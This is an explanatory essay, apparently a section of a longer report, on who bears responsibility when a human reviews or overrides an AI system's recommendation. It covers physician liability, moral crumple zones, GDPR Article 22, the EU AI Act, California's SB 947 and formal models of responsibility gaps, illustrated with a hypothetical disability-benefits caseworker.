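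Earlier fault is easier to reconcile with the principle. Like van Inwagen's ambulance driver, someone who is too drunk to control himself had an alternative earlier on. German law makes it a separate offence to get so drunk that one is no longer responsible for one's actions. According to Puppe (1974), the Federal Court of Justice and many scholars take the forbidden conduct to be the drinking itself. Bohlander, in *Selbstverschuldete Intoxikation im Strafrecht der früheren DDR*, discusses a disagreement among German judges over when offenders who got themselves drunk should lose the chance of a lighter sentence for other offences. An official who skipped her training on a system also had an earlier alternative, so she may not be able to plead that she did not know how to override it.

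### Physicians who follow or reject AI advice

A physician who relies on AI advice is more likely to be sued for negligence than prosecuted. The patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent physician in the same field would have done, and that this caused an injury. Following the software's recommendation is not a defence in itself.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this means for American physicians. If a patient is harmed, the physician's liability depends mainly on whether the treatment was the usual one for the patient's condition, as the table shows.

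| | The physician follows the advice | The physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends the usual treatment | Probably not liable | May be liable, unless she had a good reason |
| The system recommends an unusual treatment | May be liable, even if she trusted the system | Probably not liable, even if the advice was right |

Suppose an AI system recommends an unusually high dose, which is what the patient needs. A physician who gives the ordinary dose is fairly safe from a claim even if the patient gets worse, but one who gives the higher dose is exposed to a claim if something goes wrong. Price, Gerke and Cohen therefore thought the law encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

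The pressure could change direction as hospitals come to rely on these systems. If most competent physicians consult a system and follow it, a patient's lawyer can argue that its recommendation was the standard of care. The record of an override would then look like evidence that the physician ignored a warning. Fear of a claim could make her accept advice she doubts, much as the caseworker in version 2 does because of her target. Experiments can test how strongly jurors hold an override against a physician. A physician can defend herself against the claim by showing a good medical reason for the override, but a good reason for an override does not help the caseworker meet her target.

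Courts have given physicians little guidance. Mello and Guha reviewed American litigation in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), but found few decisions about AI and drew largely on older disputes over medical software. Regulators have given clearer guidance on responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected them. This demand is sensible if it applies equally to both choices because, as Sterz and colleagues warned, requiring a report only after an override can discourage overrides.

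Alternatives do matter to causation in negligence law. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a man came to a London hospital vomiting, and the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him. He died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor had been careless, but the hospital was not liable because the man would almost certainly have died even with proper treatment. This corresponds to the fourth test of an effective alternative, that the option would have changed the outcome. A physician who failed to override a system could use the same argument if overriding it would have made no difference to the patient. The argument would not protect her from professional discipline for carelessness.

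Manufacturers may soon bear more of the cost. A revised European Union directive on product liability, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured patient will be able to claim compensation from the maker of a defective system without proving that anyone was careless. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so a claim that a physician or hospital used AI carelessly still depends mostly on national law. The directive would do little for the disability claimant, because it covers injury, property damage and data loss but not a purely financial loss such as a missing benefit payment.

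### The moral crumple zone

Even when several people contributed to an accident, most of the blame may fall on whoever was operating the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the plane. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but Elish pointed out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

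The best-known prosecution of this kind followed a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car with self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

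In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Unlike the caseworker in version 1, Vasquez had a real choice. She could have kept her eyes on the road, and most people would say she was at fault. The case still supports Elish's worry, because only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, although the company had put her alone in a job that made inattention likely. Uber reached a financial settlement with members of Herzberg's family, so the criminal blame and the duty to compensate fell on different parties. Because Elish chose famous accidents, her examples cannot show how often operators are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. But this could happen at the benefits agency, where the claimant's letter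 carries the caseworker's name and does not identify the person who disabled the other options.

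## Laws that require a human able to change an AI-informed decision

Criminal and professional liability concern the person who made a decision. Other laws protect the person affected by it, such as a disability claimant, by requiring that a human be able to change what the software recommends. These laws differ on what counts as a human decision, and very few address the downsides for the human of disagreeing with the software.

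### The duty to keep an open mind

The oldest of these rules comes from administrative law, where an official with discretion must not "fetter" it. She may follow a policy but must remain willing to depart from it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company that had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders applied for a government grant towards the cost. The ministry had a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, and each cylinder cost about £20. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the policy because officials were still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

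An official can also act unlawfully by letting somebody else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company applied for permission to dig gravel out of farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected, and the agriculture minister objected to this one. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that the law gave to the housing minister.

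An agency that tells its staff always to follow an AI system's recommendations has both problems, because its policy allows no exceptions and it lets the system's designers decide cases that the law gave to officials. But it can use the recommendations as a starting point, as the ministry used its £25 limit, if someone can consider why a particular case is different.

The rule protects anyone affected by a discretionary decision. Many benefit decisions involve no discretion, because the agency has to pay everyone who meets the conditions. The disability claimant could appeal on the ground that she qualifies, without showing that the caseworker was not free to decide differently. The rule would matter more to the two applicants for one place on a rehabilitation course, because an official has to choose between them.

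### Whether a decision needs a mental process

The rule against fettering concerns whether an official made a decision properly. An Australian tax case raised a more basic question, whether an official had made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano entered some details in a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43. The letter described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano had not meant to include that sentence and did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

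Justices Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, agreed that Pintarich had read the letter correctly but disagreed about whether it recorded a decision. Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly thought he had no authority to cancel that much, and he meant to leave the question for later. So there was no decision, and Pintarich lost. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

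Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several government departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown anything it had sent out by citing its officer's private thoughts. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without reading it.

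The majority thought this situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this because officials now rely so much on automation, and his doubt seems to have been justified. Parliament can avoid the problem by statute. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, for instance, allows a computer program to make decisions that count as the agency's own.

Here, the rule that decisions need human thought protected the tax office from a letter its own machine had produced, although one might expect such a rule to protect people from machines. The rule could help a citizen who received an unfavourable letter, because she could argue that nobody had decided against her. Under Kerr's test, the letter would count as a decision, but she could still ask a court to set it aside because nobody had considered her case. His approach therefore looks fairer overall, since people could rely on favourable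 letters and challenge unfavourable ones.

### Who had the power to decide

An American ruling depended on who had made the decision to cancel a group of grants. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, had picked out the grants. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that DOGE's leading investigators admitted in depositions that they had used ChatGPT in their search for work connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion". According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Endowment's acting chair then cancelled the grants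 on the basis of what others had told him.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the federal judge Colleen McMahon held that the grant cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. She also held that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, although no statute gave them any. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that the court ordered the Endowment to restore the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

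The finding about authority would apply equally if DOGE's staff had gone through the grants by hand, so the decision does not establish that a person must check what a chatbot produces. The case resembles *Lavender* because someone outside the proper chain of command made the choice and the official with the legal power went along with it. The plaintiffs had also complained that nobody considered the grants individually, but McMahon did not include this among the three grounds in her summary of the decision.

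According to the opinion, panels of experts and then a council of private citizens recommend grants to the Endowment's chair, and chairs have accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. McMahon described this as the system that Congress had set up. A high rate of agreement with advice, whether from people or AI, therefore does not prove that an official has let someone else make her decision. It also matters where the advice comes from, whether the law provides for it and whether she has good reason to trust it. Chairs trusted the council because experts had already reviewed each proposal, but an agency could not assume that such a review had taken place for a list that a chatbot had helped to compile.

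### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human intervene, give her view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as medical records, as the disability decision would.

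Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human step were enough to avoid it, an organisation could employ someone just to approve every automated decision. The researcher Ben Wagner has called this arrangement "quasi-automation". European data protection authorities tried to rule it out in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

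The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in April 2023. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted the company's explanation that its staff investigated before closing an account, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In a companion case, the court ordered Ola to give drivers information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles that its software used to assign rides. These rulings protected drivers who might have had no claim under employment law, because Article 22 covers anyone whose data a company uses to make decisions about them.

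In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to block drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, the case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber's system blocked accounts temporarily when it detected possible fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave a driver low ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn through the platform. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger and that Uber intends to appeal.

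The 2023 ruling is more useful than the fine for judging a caseworker's role, because Uber did have staff in the process and the court looked at what they contributed. In the case that led to the fine, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to say how much intervention would have been enough.

### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, rates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

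In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the applicant's score is too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the loan applicant could not use her rights against SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, and the bank might be unable to explain it.

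The ruling focuses on how much the score influences the decision rather than on who signs it, which makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk at the end. An awkward consequence is that whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends partly on how banks behave, which SCHUFA does not control. The court also did not say how strongly a third party must rely on a score. A bank that follows the score in almost every case relies on it strongly enough, but the answer is less clear for a bank that follows it in three cases out of four. It is also unsettled how the reasoning applies when a single agency produces the score and employs the person who acts on it.

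In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22. The new version would list when a fully automated decision is allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not change the question of what a human must contribute. The European Parliament and member states' governments must approve the proposal, which is separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

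### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can add detail by regulation. The Act writes into statute the principle that token human involvement doesn't count, which in the EU appears only in guidelines and court rulings.

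The Act also allows an organisation to make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that it tells people, lets them object and gives them access to a human who can intervene. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to sensitive data, including health data, so it would cover much of what a disability benefits agency does.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and a statutory body to oversee them. These recommendations to the government have no legal force.

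Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, thinks a reviewer needs independent judgement, permission to act on it, and the practical power to do so in the time available. A caseworker can have all the independence the committee wants and still be unable to change a decision because the software doesn't let her. Crick also points out that a claimant may not know that AI played any part in her case, and so may have little reason to ask for a human.

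### The AI Act's power to override

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit requirement that a person be able to reject an AI system's output. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Two articles divide this duty between the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 is about design. The maker must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

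- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Having a working override button is therefore not enough if the organisation forbids its staff to use it.

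The Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people the system affects, but it does not require a human to decide every case. One person could meet its conditions while overseeing thousands of decisions without seeing most of them. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many systems already in use into compliance, so a benefits agency with an old system may have longer.

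Critics doubt that the requirement will work even then. The columnist McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply with the oversight duty or how it will be enforced. One important gap is that "authority" and "support" could include protecting an overseer whose employer would penalise her for overriding the system, but the Act does not spell this out. Ben Green made a more general criticism in a 2022 review of 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms. As Crick summarises it, Green argued that such policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot perform reliably, and may make a flawed system look safe. If Green is right, giving the caseworker every power in Article 14 might still do little for the claimant.

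### California's rule for dismissals

California's law is narrower, covering decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer "primarily relies" on one, it must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer cannot use the output if the reviewer is unable to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

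So the reviewer's doubts have a legal effect, which most of these laws don't give them. But the word "or" lets an employer comply with only a limited check. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker because her scanner was idle for forty minutes. Her supervisor corroborates the output by checking the scanner's log, but speaks to nobody and so doesn't learn that the worker was helping an injured colleague. While the bill was being passed, the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described this duty in stronger terms. It promised "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, when the state Senate passed the bill, but only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, after the final vote.

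The bill also became narrower in other ways. In June it still covered "deactivation" decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The signed law covers discipline and dismissal, and it protects employees but not independent contractors, as Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) notes. A contract driver who loses access to an app could therefore invoke Article 22 in Amsterdam but could not use this law in San Francisco.

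Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to reach a decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice. This helps workers, who rarely know how a decision was made. However, enforcement is weakened because the law doesn't define "primarily relies", sets a basic civil penalty of $500 per violation, and gives workers no separate right to sue. According to the National Law Review, a union can also waive the new requirements in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

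### The caseworker's screen under these laws

The table applies these laws to the first two versions of the disability case, as if the agency were in each jurisdiction and the AI Act's duties had already begun. The caseworker doubts the recommendation in both versions. SB 947 covers only employment, so in its row the same software recommends dismissing an employee.

| Law | Version 1: only "stop" works | Version 2: overrides are costly |
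|---|---|---|
| Rule against fettering | Unlawful if the law gave her a discretion | She kept her discretion, but may have used it for a bad reason |
| *Pintarich* (majority) | Perhaps no decision to stop, since she never reached that conclusion | A decision, since she chose to stop the payment |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the agency needs a law that permits it | Unclear, and depends on whether she has real authority |
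| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Unclear, for the same reason |
| AI Act | A breach by the maker or the agency, depending on who disabled the options | Possibly a breach of the agency's duty to give her authority and support |
| Humanities grants ruling | Unlawful if whoever fixed the outcome had no legal power to decide | Little help if the supervisor has lawful authority |
| SB 947 | Unlawful, since she could not corroborate the output | Lawful only if she really corroborates it, but nothing specific protects her if she refuses |

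Under nearly all these laws, Version 1 would be unlawful, or at least the reviewer's click would not count as a human decision. The laws mostly require that she can select another option and that selecting it would change the outcome, which are two of the four tests of an effective alternative. Some also have requirements about what she knows.

The laws do much less to address the remaining test, which is whether the caseworker can take the option without suffering too much for it. Version 2 fails this test or comes close to failing it. Administrative law partly helps, because an official must not base a decision on irrelevant considerations, and her own performance target is irrelevant to whether a disabled person qualifies for a payment. A court could set the decision aside if the caseworker admitted her motive, but she is unlikely to write it in the file.

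The requirement for a supervisor's signature may be easier to challenge than the target. Under the European guidelines, the human involved must have the authority to change the decision. The caseworker can stop a payment alone but needs the supervisor's approval to continue it. When she follows the recommendation, the supervisor never sees the case, so nobody with full authority to reject the recommendation has reviewed it. The agency could argue that being able to propose an override gives the caseworker enough authority if supervisors usually agree, but this argument would be weak if they rarely did.

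Requiring a second signature for the harmful option can protect people. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain kinds of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. An agency that followed this model would require two signatures to stop a disability payment and one to continue it. Version 2 does the opposite, so the extra work falls on whoever wants to continue the payment.

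A claimant could also argue from the SCHUFA ruling that, if the target leads caseworkers to follow the system in almost every case, they draw so strongly on its recommendation that the recommendation is the real decision. She would first have to persuade a court to extend the ruling from cases involving two organisations to a case involving one, and from contracts to public benefits. She would also have to answer the example of the Endowment's chairs, who followed good advice more than nine times out of ten without giving up their role. The rate of agreement would be stronger evidence if the agency's records showed that caseworkers had doubts and dropped them, or that they overrode the system more often in offices without the target.

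Under the GDPR, the agency must be able to show that it complies, so it would need evidence that caseworkers use the "continue" button and that supervisors sign, not just that the button exists. A claimant who asks for that evidence may find that the agency has never collected it.

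## Formal models that define responsibility by available actions

Courts and regulators judge case by case whether a reviewer had enough power over a decision. Some computer scientists, philosophers and economists have tried to define that power exactly by listing the actions open to each person and working out which combinations lead to harm.

### Who could have guaranteed a different result

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, turn the principle of alternative possibilities into a definition, leaving Frankfurt's objection aside. They consider people who act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. A person is counterfactually responsible for a harm if:

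1. the harm occurred; and
2. given what the others had already done, she had an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone did afterwards.

In one of their examples, two factories on a river, A and B, decide in that order whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant each. It takes 15 kg to kill the fish, so either factory can kill them alone. The disability case has the same structure if we include the designer of the caseworker's screen. The designer moves first and either restricts the menu to "stop" (m = 1) or leaves every option open (m = 0). The caseworker then either chooses to stop the payment (s = 1) or tries to continue it (s = 0). The payment wrongly stops if m or s is 1, so once m is 1, the caseworker cannot prevent it.

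| Designer | Caseworker | Payment | Counterfactually responsible | Second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | s = 0 | Continues | Nobody, since there is no harm | Nobody |
| m = 0 | s = 1 | Stops | The caseworker | Nobody |
| m = 1 | s = 0 | Stops | Nobody | The designer |
| m = 1 | s = 1 | Stops | Nobody | The designer |

When the menu is restricted, the caseworker is not responsible because she could not have kept the payment going. The designer is not responsible either, because leaving the menu open would not have guaranteed the payment, since the caseworker might have chosen "stop" anyway. The claimant loses her money and nobody is counterfactually responsible, which is a responsibility gap.

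Jiang and Naumov then ask who could have prevented the gap. If the designer had left the menu open, either the payment would have continued or the caseworker would have been responsible for stopping it. The designer could therefore have guaranteed that there was no gap. This makes her second-order responsible, which they describe as being responsible for the fact that no one is accountable.

With more people, there can also be a gap in second-order responsibility. Suppose a supplier chooses to build "stop" into the software before the agency's designer and the caseworker act. Nobody is counterfactually responsible. Nobody is second-order responsible either, because if the supplier had held back, the designer could still have created a gap by restricting the menu. But the supplier is third-order responsible, because holding back would have guaranteed that somebody was responsible at the first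 or second order.

Jiang and Naumov prove that this always ends if n people each act once, in turn, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm. The gap of order n is then empty, which means that whenever the harm occurs, somebody is responsible at some order from 1 to n. This follows by working backward from the last person. If everyone else followed a combination of actions that avoids the harm, she could have prevented the harm, so she is responsible at the first order. If everyone but the last two people followed that combination, the first of the two could have ensured that either there was no harm or the last person was responsible for it. The same reasoning works back to the person who acted first.

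The theorem guarantees that someone is responsible, but it does not settle how much blame each order of responsibility carries. "Second-order" also seems too weak a term for the designer, who took away the claimant's money as surely as if she had clicked "stop" herself. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) discusses another definition that describes her better. A person is responsible for "seeing to" a harm if her action removed the last possibility of avoiding it. This applies to the designer whenever she restricts the menu, and to the caseworker when she chooses "stop" from an unrestricted one.

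However, when people act in turn, at most one of them can remove the last possibility of avoiding the harm. Suppose an agency stops a payment only after two reviewers have signed, one after the other. If both sign wrongly, only the second is responsible for seeing to the harm, though the first was just as careless. Under the counterfactual definition, both are responsible because either could have prevented the harm by refusing to sign.

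Mohsen and Naumov treat this as a design goal. A procedure has "peer k-oversight" if at least k participants are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. The two-signature rule has peer 2-oversight, while version 1 of the disability case lacks even peer 1-oversight. They prove that if an organisation can achieve k-oversight by dividing up the decisions differently, it can do so with only k participants. They have teams of AI agents particularly in mind, but the result applies equally to people. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls it "diffusion" when two or more participants are responsible for the same outcome, and defines procedures that rule it out. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first missed, but each reviewer may also leave the checking to the other.

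### Whether a guarantee is too much to require

In version 2 of the disability case, an override needs a supervisor's signature. Suppose supervisors sign 99 out of 100 override requests. The caseworker accepts a recommendation that she knows is wrong, and the payment stops. She could not have guaranteed that it would continue, because the supervisor might have refused to sign, and the supervisor never saw the case. Therefore, nobody is counterfactually responsible, and the caseworker is only second-order responsible, like the designer who disabled the options.

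*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives a larger example, the launch of a Minuteman missile. The US President must give the order, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If they launch, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. But if the country is under nuclear attack and the President fails to order a retaliatory strike, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the officers might not have turned their keys even if ordered to.

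Naumov and Tao study procedures with two possible outcomes, where everyone knows what has happened so far. They show that such a procedure avoids these gaps only if every route through it includes a point at which one person can guarantee either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship". In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question herself or leave it to a committee of three. She remains responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the question either way. By the same reasoning, a manager who could decide cases herself stays responsible for those she hands over to software.

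The benefits agency could therefore close the gap in version 2 by letting the caseworker continue payments alone or by giving the supervisor the final decision in every case. Either change might be a good idea, but it is hard to believe that a 1 per cent chance of refusal clears the caseworker of responsibility under the present rules.

Majority votes cause a similar difficulty. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people voting by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat. All three vote to kill it. Since two votes are enough, none of them could have saved the cat by voting differently. None is therefore counterfactually responsible, though most people would say that all three are responsible.

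In another respect the definition is too easy to satisfy. If Alice holds a long and a short straw so that Bob can't tell which is which, and he draws the wrong one, the definition counts him as responsible because he could have drawn the other, even though he didn't know which one to draw. Naumov and Tao therefore follow earlier researchers in requiring that a person also know how to prevent the outcome, which brings back part of the knowledge condition.

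### Avoiding a contribution instead of the outcome

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), require less control. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she is capable of making her own decisions, contributed causally to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. She does not need to have been able to prevent the outcome.

To decide whether someone contributed, they use a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action contributed if it was enough to produce the outcome when combined with some of the other things that actually happened, and those things would not have been enough without it. Any two of the three votes were enough to kill the cat and one vote was not, so each person contributed. Each could also have voted to spare the cat, so all three are responsible.

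This account also gives more natural results for the benefits agency. The designer who restricted the menu contributed to the loss and could have avoided contributing, so she is responsible for it, with no need for a second order. In version 2, the caseworker is responsible whether or not the supervisor would have signed, provided that she could reasonably be expected to override the system. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees describe a driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker, who then uses it in a bank robbery. The driver could have refused, but he could not reasonably be expected to, so he is not responsible for the robbery.

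The two approaches differ most clearly on version 4, the one with the hidden reversal. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, it is the same as version 1, because the outcome was fixed before the caseworker acted. For Braham and van Hees, the fixed outcome does not excuse her. In their example, two snipers shoot the same victim, and either shot would have killed him. They hold the first sniper responsible even though the second was certain to fire.

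The builders of the reversal are more like another of Braham and van Hees's characters, an assassin who plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if a rival has not poisoned him that morning. The rival poisons him, so the assassin never fires. If the assassin's plan counts as his action, he is a cause of the death under the NESS test, because the plan was enough to ensure it. Braham and van Hees think this is clearly wrong and that the test should apply to what each person actually did. On that basis, the caseworker's click caused the loss and the unused reversal did not.

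One drawback is that a person can escape responsibility without helping anyone. Suppose that in version 1 every case closes automatically with "stop" at five o'clock. A caseworker who refuses to click avoids contributing to the loss, but the claimant still loses her money. The agency might reasonably prefer someone who stays at her desk and telephones a supervisor, even if the call is unlikely to work.

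### Gaps, fragmentation and dictators

The weaker condition removes many gaps, but not all. For example, suppose two friends agree to meet without saying where, there are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither had a choice that made a meeting more likely, so neither is responsible for missing the other. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap a void.

They describe a second problem, fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee's votes are tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. The member who voted for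 Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but the member who voted for Alice is not.

The same thing could happen with a disability payment. Suppose the designer disables "continue" but leaves "reduce" and "stop", and the caseworker chooses "stop". The designer is responsible for the claimant not getting her full payment, and the caseworker is responsible for her getting nothing when she could have had a reduced amount.

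Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of procedures, only a dictatorship can rule out both voids and fragmentation. A dictator here is someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. An organisation that divides its decisions between several people must therefore accept that one or the other can arise. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation, because voids can let managers escape blame for serious harms. That seems right for the agency, where the designer and the caseworker made different mistakes and could each answer for their own.

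The theorem shows only that at least one possible course of events leads to a void or to fragmentation, and that course may be very unlikely. Any feature of an outcome also counts as relevant in the theorem, even whether the new colleague is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof doesn't need every feature, so the problems are unlikely to be confined to trivial features.

### Measuring the human share

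These definitions apply to one decision at a time. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, instead measure how much a person contributes on average over many decisions. They use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a choice between two options, their formula is:

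Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the person's choices. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know what the system recommended. If the person always follows the system, no entropy remains and her share is 0. If her choices are unrelated to its recommendations, her share is 1.

Suppose a system recommends "stop" in half of all cases and "continue" in the other half, and the caseworker agrees with 90 per cent of each. She then stops half the payments, so H(X) is 1 bit. The entropy that remains is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so her share is 47 per cent. If she agrees with 99 per cent of the recommendations, her share falls to about 8 per cent.

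The measure helps identify a reviewer who hardly affects the results, but it is a poor guide to blame, and Douer and Meyer present it only as a measure of causal responsibility. A caseworker who checks every file and agrees with an excellent system gets the same low score as one who never opens a file, while one who ignores both the file and the system and tosses a coin gets a perfect score. The score also depends on what is measured. In version 4, a caseworker's clicks might often differ from the recommendations, which would give her a high share even though she never kept a payment going.

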